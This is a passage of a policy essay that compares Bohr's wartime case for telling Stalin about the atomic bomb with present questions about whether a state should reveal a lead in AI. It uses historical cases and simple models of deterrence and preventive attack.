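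Oppenheimer believed the remark was meant to spare the Americans the worst accusations of double-dealing. Byrnes gave another motive for saying so little. In a 1965 television program, which N.Z.P.A.-Reuter reported in *War-time Ally Mistrusted*, he said that after the test neither he nor Truman was eager for the Soviets to enter the war against Japan.

On August 12, nineteen days after that conversation and three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published the Smyth Report, a book about the project. Its author, the physicist Henry Smyth, described the main ways of producing uranium and plutonium for bombs but left out the design of the weapon. Groves supported publication partly because it would show scientists that they could discuss what was in the book and nothing else. The United States released the report to everyone at once and asked for nothing in return.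 The report revealed far more than Bohr had wanted to tell Stalin at the outset. The Army removed a sentence about an unexpected problem in the plutonium reactors from a later edition, and Soviet translators reportedly noticed the deletion.

### Stimson changes his mind

By September Stimson had decided that waiting was the greater risk. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), dated September 11, he argued that excluding the Soviets would start a desperate secret arms race. He thought it mattered less whether they got the bomb in four years or twenty than whether they were willing partners when they did. He warned that Soviet distrust would grow if the Americans kept negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip." He had also given up on using the bomb to make the Soviet government more liberal.

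Stimson's offer mostly concerned what the United States intended to do with the bomb. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It would also lock away its existing bombs if all three governments promised not to use a bomb without the others' consent. The three might also share the benefits of peaceful atomic energy. Stimson wanted Washington to make the offer directly to Moscow after consulting the British, because he thought the Soviets would ignore a proposal from a large group of nations. He did not suggest revealing how to make a bomb, as Robert Patterson pointed out in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*.

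When the cabinet met on September 21, however, it debated whether to give away the secret. The Truman Library's notes, *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945*, show Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson asking why the United States should give everything and receive nothing. Attorney General Tom Clark wanted to keep carrying "a big stick." Truman had to explain that he was considering exchanging only scientific knowledge, not industrial methods. Six people plainly agreed with Stimson, a seventh agreed but wanted a six-month pause, and three opposed him, so the description of the cabinet as unenthusiastic in the Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control* seems a little harsh. In polls that month, by contrast, about 70% of Americans and more than 90% of the members of Congress questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets.

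*Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), an online archive entry, summarizes a memorandum to Truman from Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. Acheson argued that secrecy was futile because other countries already knew the theory, but that the first approach to Moscow needn't involve any substantial disclosure beyond what the United States had already published. Scientific exchange could follow gradually, with inspection to back a mutual promise not to build weapons.

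Meanwhile Byrnes tried his own approach at a foreign ministers' conference in London, hoping that the American monopoly would make the Soviets more flexible. Their foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and the conference ended with little progress. In November Truman and the leaders of Britain and Canada took the kind of multinational approach that Stimson had warned against. They adopted a plan by Bush for exchanging information in stages through the United Nations, with inspection to guard against cheating.

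### What Moscow already knew

American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940, mainly to keep them from Germany. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, and he expected foreign scientists to respond. In early 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he searched the journals in a university library in Voronezh. He found no response and almost nothing on fission by the leading American physicists. He concluded from this silence that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin that April. Soviet spies in London had already sent home British documents about a bomb, so the effect of Flerov's letter is uncertain.

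The spies told the Soviets how to build the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist working for the British, began passing information to the Soviets in 1941 and reached Los Alamos in August 1944. In June 1945 he gave his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and told him about the coming test. Theodore Hall, a nineteen-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, offered his help to Soviet intelligence in the autumn of 1944. Neither man knew about the other, so Moscow could check their reports against each other. Hall later said he had feared an American monopoly. Bohr feared one too, but he proposed sharing almost no technical information at first and asking for openness in return, whereas Hall gave away technical secrets without getting anything for his country.

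Fuchs had been at Los Alamos for more than a month when Bush assured Roosevelt that the military side of the project was very secure. Churchill and Roosevelt had ordered inquiries into Bohr that same week, but Bush and Groves saw little danger that Bohr would be careless with the more sensitive secrets, as Bush wrote in another *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944).

The managers of the Manhattan Project kept the secret from the American public and Congress much better than from the Soviet Union. They spent about $2 billion, and only a handful of congressional leaders knew what it was for. As a senator in 1943, Truman asked about one of the project's plants, and Stimson persuaded him to drop the matter. Secrecy therefore kept the bomb secret from most of the people who might have challenged the Hyde Park decision. Stalin did know about the project, and Fuchs had been reporting to the Soviets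 for more than three years when Truman received his first full briefing.

The mismatch continued after the war. In October 1945 the astronomer Harlow Shapley told members of Congress that the Soviet Union was thoroughly familiar with the bomb's technical secrets. TASS, the Soviet news agency, passed his remarks on to Moscow in a secret digest.

### Could earlier disclosure have changed Stalin's course?

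If Roosevelt had revealed the project's existence in 1944, he would have told Stalin very little that was new. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the program, states that Bohr knew the Russians had been aware of it since 1942. But spies such as Fuchs couldn't tell Stalin whether Roosevelt would choose to confide in him. Every month of silence hid little from Stalin and gave him more reason to think that his allies meant to exclude him. The case for telling him was therefore stronger than it looked at the time, when Stimson believed that the spies had learned nothing important.

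Telling Stalin about the bomb might not have made much difference. The historian David Holloway, who studied the Soviet side in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought that Stalin's own outlook made a different outcome hard to imagine. Stalin distrusted his allies and regarded military power as the basis of international politics, so he would probably have wanted his own bomb whatever they told him. Oppenheimer had already said, in the talk that Meade edited, that nothing he knew of Stalin's behavior gave "any shred of hope" that Bohr's plan would have worked.

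Holloway's account also suggests one way disclosure could have backfired. The Soviet project was small until August 1945, partly because Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, hadn't grasped how important the bomb was. Beria suspected some of the intelligence was a trick. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put Beria in charge of a crash program. If Roosevelt had sent an envoy in 1944 to discuss a weapon that would transform world politics, Stalin might have started that program a year earlier.

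Martin Sherwin was more sympathetic to Bohr. In *A World Destroyed* (1975), he argued that wartime secrecy was also a choice about postwar diplomacy, and that Roosevelt turned down a real alternative when he sided with Churchill. Gar Alperovitz had gone further in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), arguing that Truman's advisers saw the bomb as a way to press the Soviets over Eastern Europe, and that this helped bring on the Cold War. If he was right, American conduct caused part of the hostility that others attribute to Stalin's character. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), put more weight on Soviet spying. A Soviet code clerk defected in Canada in September 1945 with evidence of atomic espionage, which would have made it very hard for an American president to argue for trusting Moscow.

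Soviet behavior after the war only weakly supports Holloway over Bohr. When Byrnes finally raised international control in Moscow in December 1945, he feared the Soviets would ask him how to make a bomb. They agreed to a United Nations commission and showed little interest in discussing the subject, then rejected the American plan for control in 1946. But Bohr had predicted that an offer made after the bomb was ready would look like coercion.

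The evidence supports a modest version of Bohr's case. A private approach in 1944 or early 1945 would have revealed little that Stalin didn't know, and it might have made him slightly less suspicious. It almost certainly wouldn't have stopped him from building a bomb. Oppenheimer thought that acting on Bohr's advice might also have cured Americans of their "delusions about the effectiveness of secrecy," however Stalin responded. Groves, for example, had estimated that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. It tested its first in August 1949, four years after the American one, and Holloway estimated that espionage had saved it only a year or two.

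### How far the comparison with AI holds

Writers on AI have drawn conflicting lessons from this history. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the plans for controlling atomic energy, starting with Bohr's, as a guide to governing AI, and concluded that secrecy is likely to play an important and perhaps harmful part. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI companies should guard their algorithms as closely as Enrico Fermi's group guarded a 1940 measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, misled by a faulty measurement of their own, relied on scarce heavy water instead.

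These lessons are compatible because they concern different secrets. Fermi's group kept a method secret, at least from Germany, while Flerov inferred that a project existed. An AI company could keep a training technique secret for a time, but its sudden silence could still reveal that it had found something. Silence is a weaker clue in AI than it was in physics, though. Flerov noticed the change because physicists normally published everything, whereas many AI companies already withhold their methods for commercial reasons.

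Theft could also matter more in AI. Fuchs gave the Soviets a design, but they still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, which took them four years. A spy who copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them. But AI companies are openly trying to build more capable systems, so a leading state has no secret like the existence of the Manhattan Project to reveal. It could still tell its rival how far it has got and what it intends to do.

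Bohr's argument about timing applies better to AI, though it is harder to act on. The first explosion in 1945 clearly marked when the United States had a working bomb. AI has no equivalent event, so two governments may disagree about whether the leader already has a decisive strategic advantage. An offer that the leader considers early may look to its rival like an ultimatum. Bohr could also appeal to a wartime alliance, which the United States and China don't have.

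The leader in AI may also have much less time to decide. The American government took ten months after Hiroshima to present a plan for control to the United Nations, and its monopoly lasted another three years. If an AI lead is six to nine months, as David Sacks estimated in June 2026, a government that took ten months would make its offer after its rival had built a comparable system.

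## What could a state gain by showing that it is ahead?

Bohr wanted the United States to approach Stalin before it had a bomb. Most recent American proposals for AI reverse this order. The United States would get far ahead, let its rival see the lead, and then talk. The visible lead is meant to discourage the rival from racing, deter it from aggression, improve the leader's terms in negotiation and attract allies. Each effect depends on a different belief, and a rival can easily hold one without the others.

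### What others would have to believe

A rival will drop out of a race, or at least spend less on it, if it believes that it can't afford to catch up and that coming second is worth little. A government that had watched a demonstration of the nine-month model might accept that it can't afford to catch up but still see value in coming second. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organization, raises this possibility in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Mueller writes that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, because they expect China to use it more effectively. They would meanwhile spy on American research. A demonstration would mainly help such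 a rival decide what to steal.

A state needs more than a visible lead in AI to deter aggression. To be deterred, a government considering seizing an island has to believe that the leader's AI has already changed how a war would go, for example through better targeting, and that the leader would use it. Test scores can't show either. It also needs reassurance that the leader will leave it alone if it holds back. Even a widely known lead may deter only some kinds of aggression. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and had dropped two of them, when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948. The bomb may have helped deter Stalin from shooting down the aircraft that supplied the city, but it didn't prevent the blockade.

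In negotiation, the leader wants its rival to expect the lead to last or grow, and so to think that waiting will make the terms worse. The rival must also trust the leader to keep the deal, which is harder when the lead is bigger. A state that is nine months ahead still has reasons to honor an agreement, but one with a decisive strategic advantage can offer little assurance beyond a promise.

Allies have to believe that the leader will stay ahead and share what it has. In 1946 nobody doubted the American lead in atomic weapons, but Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain despite Roosevelt's agreement at Hyde Park. Britain then built its own bomb. Anton Leicht, speaking on a podcast from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, thinks that what other countries need most from AI is access to frontier models. He suggests that they build data centers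 for the leading companies in return for guaranteed access, at least on a par with the American commercial market. The United States has some reason to agree. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and estimates with a financial model that a year's delay would cost an American data center more than a doubling in electricity prices. An ally that can supply land and power quickly can therefore bargain for access.

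### Plans that depend on a visible lead

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Aschenbrenner argues for both strict secrecy and an eventual offer to rivals. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he estimates that keeping American algorithms secret could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the computing power. He also wants model weights protected and doubts that companies could keep out Chinese spies without government help. In the chapter *The Project*, he predicts a government AGI program by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site.

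In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner proposes that Washington offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win decisively. It would promise to stay out of China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He expects Chinese leaders to agree because they would know that they had lost, and he hopes that an early enough offer would prevent a last attempt at sabotage.

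Secrecy is easiest while China's leaders don't grasp what AGI would mean, but the offer works only once they are convinced that the race is over. Aschenbrenner believes they haven't grasped it yet, and he takes some comfort from this because their spies are therefore not trying as hard as they could. He expects visible leaps in capability to change that. The essay barely explains how American officials would convince Chinese leaders that the race was over without revealing some of the laboratories' secrets. It also leaves the commitment problem unsolved. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would let the United States destroy China's nuclear forces without serious losses. If he is right, China would be signing an agreement that the United States could safely break.

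Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out an "entente" strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would scale up its AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and use AI to gain military superiority. It would share the benefits of AI with any country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same bargain than resisting "a superior foe." The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the main passage in *The Hopium Wars*, which attacks the idea.

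Amodei's plan is aimed at other countries as much as at the rival, and none of them would join the coalition because of a lead they couldn't see. The coalition would also have to recruit them before its lead ended. Amodei says that even a temporary advantage might be enough, but countries that expect the advantage to be temporary have a reason to wait before choosing sides. In January 2026, as The Decoder reported, he added that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic opponents. If other countries believed that democracies would keep to this limit, they would find the coalition's military superiority less frightening.

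In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, as quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). The original Manhattan Project hid its purpose from nearly all of Congress, while the commission was asking Congress to set up and pay for this one. The research inside it would probably still be secret. The same paper cites a RAND report that found that, without government help, it might be impossible to stop determined states from stealing model weights. A rival would therefore know that the United States was trying to win but not whether it was ahead. This is bad for the leader, because announcing a race can alarm a rival without giving it any reason to drop out.

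Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the most detailed claims about what a lead would bring. It describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls and curbed the distillation of American models, and American companies are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, compared with "at least several months" when the paper appeared. China has nothing comparable to the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects such a lead to deter aggression, give the United States leverage over China on AI governance and trade, and attract partners and scientists who then help to extend the lead. In the second future, the United States does little, Chinese models stay a few months behind, and much of the world adopts them because they are cheap.

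Anthropic wants the American lead to be public, but it also wants to keep China from getting the means to match it. It asks the government to promote exports of American AI, restrict Chinese access to American models and make clear that distillation attacks are illegal. These goals partly conflict. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories distill American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and such accounts are harder to spot among more customers in more countries. The paper is also vague about how the lead would deter anyone. Its clearest example is cybersecurity, where better models would help defenders block the routes that Chinese hackers use, but this would do little to stop an invasion. Anthropic would profit from most of the policies it recommends, which is a reason to check its claims about their benefits carefully.

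### Sputnik and AlphaGo

The two best-known displays of a technological lead seem to have made the rival try harder. One was the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. Within a year the United States had created NASA, a new military research agency and a large program of federal support for education. America's allies also moved closer to it. In December 1957 NATO governments agreed in principle to host American missiles, and in 1958 Congress restored the nuclear cooperation with Britain that it had ended in 1946.

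Some of this would have happened without Sputnik. The United States had announced its own satellite program in 1955 and had already made long-range missiles a high priority. Supporters of federal spending on schools had sought it for years, and the alarm over Sputnik helped them win. President Eisenhower played down the satellite and resisted much of the spending his critics wanted.

The evidence is more direct for a later Soviet success, Yuri Gagarin's flight on April 12, 1961, which made him the first person in space. Eight days later President Kennedy sent his vice president a memorandum asking whether any space program promised "dramatic results in which we could win." In May he proposed landing a man on the moon. Kennedy was thus looking for a contest that the United States could win, because it had lost the last one. But American-backed Cuban exiles had just failed to overthrow Fidel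 Castro, so Kennedy needed a success for other reasons too.

AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor who once ran Google's business in China, called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment" in *AI Superpowers* (2018). Two professors who had advised the government on AI told the *New York Times* in 2017 that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians.

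Testimony from advisers is better evidence than the order of events, but it doesn't show that China would have neglected AI without AlphaGo's matches. The government had already listed AI as a priority of its Internet Plus program in July 2015, so the matches probably sped up a plan that was coming anyway. DeepMind also published AlphaGo's methods in the journal *Nature*, and within about a year the Chinese company Tencent had a program that could beat professional players. DeepMind could have shown its lead without giving rivals this help.

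A display can spur a rival because it shows the value of catching up as well as the size of the gap. Suppose a government thinks that it has a 30% chance of catching up and that catching up would be worth 100. It should be willing to spend up to 30. If a demonstration then convinces it that the chance is only 15% but that catching up would be worth 300, it should be willing to spend up to 45, even though it has learned that it is further behind than it thought.

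This suggests that showing a lead discourages a rival most when the rival already knows what is at stake. The Soviet navy already knew in the 1980s why quiet submarines mattered, whereas Chinese politicians may have first learned that AI mattered from AlphaGo in 2016. Most governments now know that it does, so later demonstrations might discourage them more than AlphaGo did. Sputnik and AlphaGo are also a biased sample, because governments announce crash programs but rarely announce that they have given up.

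Tegmark argues that if the West pursues the entente strategy, China will almost certainly race too, and both will neglect safety in building machines that neither can control. *Against Aschenbrenner* extends this objection from demonstrations to rhetoric, arguing that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. Both objections are plausible, but China had adopted its national AI plan seven years before Amodei and Aschenbrenner wrote, so their essays can at most have intensified an existing competition.

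### Why nuclear weapons limit what a lead can buy

In a chapter in the same collection as Mueller's, Fearon argues that no AI lead is likely to give a state much power to coerce a nuclear-armed rival. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. If some of the weapons would survive any attack, their owner can make it too dangerous for others to invade or to demand anything vital. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet American advantages in wealth and weapons haven't enabled Washington to stop its nuclear program.

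Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

To change this, AI would have to provide either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defense. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same moment. If it took 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only 37%. A real attack could succeed despite some failures, but nobody could find out how many by rehearsing it against the actual enemy. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the odds. Even if one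 state had a perfect missile shield, its enemy could smuggle bombs into the country or deliver them by sea.

Aschenbrenner believes that a lead in AI could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. He imagines sensors that locate the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every missile an enemy has. Fearon argues that the rival would have many possible countermeasures and that the leader could never be confident enough to attack, though he doesn't prove that such weapons are impossible. His argument is weaker if the rival has little time to respond, and Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to squeeze decades of military progress into a few years. But if the lead is decisive because of its speed, displaying it is a mistake. By Green and Long's conditions, a state should then hide its ability to find submarines,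 because revealing it would prompt the rival to put some of its nuclear weapons elsewhere.

Fearon's limit protects only countries with nuclear weapons, and only on matters for which they would risk nuclear war. He accepts that a lead in AI might help a state seize or defend less important territory, and that better targeting could help China in the opening stage of an attack on Taiwan. Trade and technical standards, where Anthropic hopes for leverage, seldom justify nuclear threats.

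Studies of nuclear superiority give Fearon mixed support. In 2013 Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that states with nuclear weapons were no more successful than other states at making coercive threats. In the same issue of *International Organization*, Matthew Kroenig found that when two nuclear powers faced each other in a crisis, the one with more warheads was more likely to get its way. If Kroenig is right, leaders sometimes back down because their opponent has an advantage that, on Fearon's reasoning, shouldn't matter much.

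### Power that others only believe in

Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for deterrence than what it can actually do. A state whose lead could never defeat a nuclear power might still win concessions from a nuclear rival that believed the lead was decisive, or attract allies who wanted to be on the winning side. The same belief could instead frighten the rival into attacking.

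The Soviet Union tried to exploit this kind of belief after Sputnik. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and many Americans believed there was a "missile gap." In 1958 he demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin, but they stayed. By late 1961 American satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, and the United States was building hundreds. The boasts brought Khrushchev several years of prestige, but they also strengthened the case for the American build-up.

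Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell the military potential of AGI if its rival is insecure. He admits that the American government could do little to moderate expectations, because companies have strong incentives to raise them to attract investment. Companies may also raise them for other reasons. Amodei, for example, was trying to persuade American politicians to regulate AI when he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Claude Mythos Preview "proves beyond doubt" that AI models have become tools of national strategic consequence. Chinese officials could read the essay too.

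## When would a visible lead provoke an attack?

A rival that believes the leader's AI is about to become decisive may attack while it still can, even if the leader has no plan to harm it. This is an example of Fearon's commitment problem, because the leader can't make a binding promise about how it will act once it is much stronger.

A hypothetical example shows why the leader can't always buy the rival off. Suppose two states share something worth 100 a year for ten years. If they fight today, each side loses 20 and the rival has an even chance of taking everything, so war is worth 480 to the rival (half of 1,000, minus 20). If the rival waits a year, the leader's AI will cut the rival's chance of winning to 10%. War will then be worth only 70 to the rival (a tenth of the remaining 900, minus 20), and the leader will have no reason to offer more than that. Even if the leader hands over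 the whole 100 this year, the rival gets only 170 by waiting. Both sides would do better by splitting the 100 evenly every year, but the rival attacks now because the leader could drop that arrangement in the second year.

A smaller shift in power wouldn't cause a war. If the rival's chance of winning fell only to 45%, it could get up to 485 by waiting, slightly more than by fighting.

### A rule for the rival

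The rival must also ask whether an attack would work and what it would cost. As a simple rule, it attacks if

p × s × L > C

Here p is the probability the rival assigns to the leader gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and s is the chance that an attack would prevent this. L is what the rival loses if the leader succeeds, and C is what it loses by attacking, including from any retaliation.

Suppose L is 100, s is 0.5 and C is 20. The rival then attacks only if p is above 0.4. At first it puts p at 0.3, so it expects a benefit of 15 from attacking, which is less than the cost. When the leader demonstrates the nine-month model, p rises to 0.6, the expected benefit doubles to 30, and the rival attacks. But if the leader also reveals that it runs the model at dozens of dispersed sites, s might fall to 0.2 and the benefit to 12. Even a rival certain of the leader's success would then only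 break even.

| What the rival learns | p | s | Expected benefit of attacking | Attack at a cost of 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 | No |
| The model's strength | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 | Yes |
| The model's strength and its dispersed sites | 0.6 | 0.2 | 12 | No |
| Only that all the work happens at one known site | 0.3 | 0.9 | 27 | Yes |

In the last row, the leader provokes an attack without revealing anything about its model.

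The rule is crude. It treats an attack as either a success or a failure, though most attacks only delay the target. It ignores the rival's other options, such as racing harder or stealing the weights, which may be better than attacking even when the benefit of an attack exceeds C. C also varies widely with the method. If the rival could sabotage the leader anonymously, with a C of 5, dispersing the sites wouldn't be enough to deter it, because the benefit would still be 12.

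Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows what value the leadership would assign to p. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by the think tank IAPS, notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. Their doubts keep p low for now, which leaves more room for a convincing American demonstration to raise it.

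### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies shifts in power that a state causes by investing in its military. In its model, there is peace if the rival can see perfectly whether the state has invested, because the state knows that a large, rapid build-up would bring an attack before it took effect, and so doesn't start one. If the rival can't see, the state is tempted to build in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, sometimes when the state hasn't invested at all.

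Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit an innocent target. The rule gives the same result, because if an attack is certain to work, the threshold for p falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and a fairly weak suspicion is enough to provoke one.

The open state in the model stays safe by giving up its build-up, so a leader that revealed its AI program and then carried on would not get the same protection. Threats may also have less effect on AI than on weapons programs, because companies build AI models to make money and their government may be unwilling or unable to stop them.

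Another kind of uncertainty can help keep the peace. Most models of preventive war assume that states know in advance how power will shift. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states instead estimate future power from past and present capabilities, and they fight less often than the standard models predict. This is compatible with Debs and Monteiro's result, because their rival doesn't know whether the other side is arming, while the states in *Peaceful Uncertainty* don't know how much power will shift. A rival that sees an AI model demonstrated learns something about both. The demonstration might calm a government that had imagined something worse, or alarm one that had assumed AI wouldn't matter much.

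### Waiting until the rival is nearly finished

A state that fears a rival's program can wait after learning of it before deciding whether to attack. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state building a nuclear weapon in two stages while another watches with imperfect intelligence. The watching state waits because war would harm it and the program may stall. If it learns that the program has reached the second stage, it attacks immediately.

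If the watcher hears nothing, it grows more suspicious. Suppose the program has a 20% chance of finishing each stage in any year, and the watcher would know at once about a finished bomb. By Bas and Coe's formula, after one year without news there is a 17% chance that the program has reached the second stage. After three years the chance is 38%, and after five it is 50%. Eventually the watcher may attack without proof, and may be mistaken. A leader in AI therefore can't count on silence to keep a rival calm if the rival already knows the program exists. If its work were still at an early stage, the leader could calm the rival by proving so.

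In this model, better intelligence makes mistaken wars less likely but usually makes war more likely overall, because the watcher more often catches a program that is close to success. The exception is a watcher that starts with poor intelligence and little patience, since evidence that the program is not close to success may persuade it to wait. A large increase in the program's speed also tends to make the attack come earlier, often so much earlier that the state becomes less likely to get its weapon.

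To test the theory, Bas and Coe counted a program as nearing success if intelligence agencies thought it might produce a bomb within four years. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, states attacked in about 6% of those cases, compared with 1.9% of the others, and were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider attacking. These figures depend on American intelligence estimates, even when the potential attacker was another state, such as Israel. But a cross-national study summarized by the Rising Powers Initiative also found that the risk of attack rises as a state approaches the bomb and drops sharply once it has one. An AI leader may have no equally clear sign that its dangerous period is over.

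### Osirak in 1981 and Iraq in 2003

Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor in Iraq doesn't fit this pattern well. Bas and Coe classify the program as far from success because Iraq hadn't finished the reactor. But the reactor was easy to find, since French companies were building it near Baghdad and Iraq had accepted international inspection. Israeli leaders attacked early partly because bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material over the city, which means that C in the rule was about to rise.

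Inspection also failed to protect countries other than Iraq. Many of the programs that states targeted in the cases covered by Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were officially peaceful and under international safeguards. Inspectors can report what a program is doing now, but an attacker may worry about what its owner will do with it later.

*Revisiting Osirak*, a history based on new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also led it to start a secret weapons program. Ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb, although Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq by as much as fifteen years. American commanders didn't know about many of Iraq's nuclear sites when they bombed the country in 1991. An attacker that counts only the immediate damage will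 therefore overestimate s. A bombed AI company might likewise reopen as a secret government program.

By 2003 Iraq had the opposite problem. It had given up its nuclear program and destroyed its chemical and biological weapons after the 1991 war, but it had done some of this secretly, kept poor records and obstructed inspectors for years. Saddam Hussein told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about the American reaction. The ambiguity that was supposed to deter Iran made the Americans more suspicious. Iraq let inspectors return in November 2002, but the United States invaded the following March. Neither those inspectors nor the American investigators who searched after the invasion found active weapons programs.

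Debs and Monteiro use the 2003 invasion of Iraq to illustrate their theory. American leaders expected to win quickly, and overthrowing the government would certainly have ended any weapons program, so they needed only a modest suspicion to think an attack worthwhile. Many critics of the Bush administration believe it wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons. If so, Iraq might have been invaded even if it had revealed everything, which makes the case weaker evidence about secrecy.

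Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear program in June 2025. Iran was a threshold state, meaning it could have built nuclear weapons fairly quickly but hadn't. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) explains that this position might deter enemies, who would fear pushing Iran into building a bomb, but might also invite a preventive attack. On the night Israel struck, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran was a year or even months from a weapon. Most intelligence agencies and nuclear experts had believed otherwise, according to The Cipher Brief. Even after the attack, American and Israeli intelligence gave no clear answer on whether it had set Iran back by months or years, according to *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. If governments can't agree on how far an attack set back a heavily monitored nuclear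 program, their estimates before an attack on an AI program may be little better than guesses.

### Would the leader or the follower attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is the fullest study of preventive attack in AI. Its framework, which the newsletter Import AI quotes, has four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power (roughly p and L), the effectiveness of preventive action (s), its cost (C), and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The simple rule has no term for the last of these, but it could be treated as a reduction in C, since a government that expects to fight eventually saves less by keeping the peace now.

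Burdette and Demelash analyzed three scenarios in which these pressures might lead to war and concluded that the absolute probability of war is low. They found a preventive attack more likely when a state is trying to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent a monopoly. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the paper, reaches the same conclusions. The danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and lasting benefits from being first.

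Under this rule, a state with a monopoly on AGI might be more likely to attack than a follower. It has seen what AGI can do, so it has less doubt that AGI would be dangerous in a rival's hands, and it may expect its own AI to lower C. If its p is 0.7 and its C is 20, with the other numbers unchanged, it expects a benefit of 35, which exceeds C, so it attacks. A follower has only a forecast of what AGI can do, and it would be attacking a stronger enemy. If its p is 0.3 and its C is 40, it expects a benefit of only 15 and holds back. A state that is three months behind and catching up may therefore risk more by showing its progress than the leader does.

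Nuclear history offers some support for the low absolute estimate. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union during its four years of nuclear monopoly, although some Americans urged it to. In 1963 and 1964 American officials studied ways to destroy China's nuclear facilities, but the United States did not attack them. These two decisions can't show that another government would make the same choice, particularly if it thought it had only months to decide.

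According to Import AI, this research implies that people who tell governments how powerful AI may become could be making an attack more likely. They could instead say little and hope that leaders adjust once the technology arrives, but a government that learned late about a decisive lead would have less time to look for options other than force.

### Three ways to avert an attack

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack on an AI program into denial, punishment and reassurance.

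Denial lowers s. The leader can intercept attacks, harden its buildings and software, keep spare capacity, or hide its facilities so that an attacker aims at the wrong place, which is the main defensive reason for secrecy. But the leader pays for most of these measures in advance, and the rival can attack whatever remains unprotected. Denial is also weak, as Mueller notes, when a rival would lose almost nothing if its attack failed, because it may then attack even with little chance of success.

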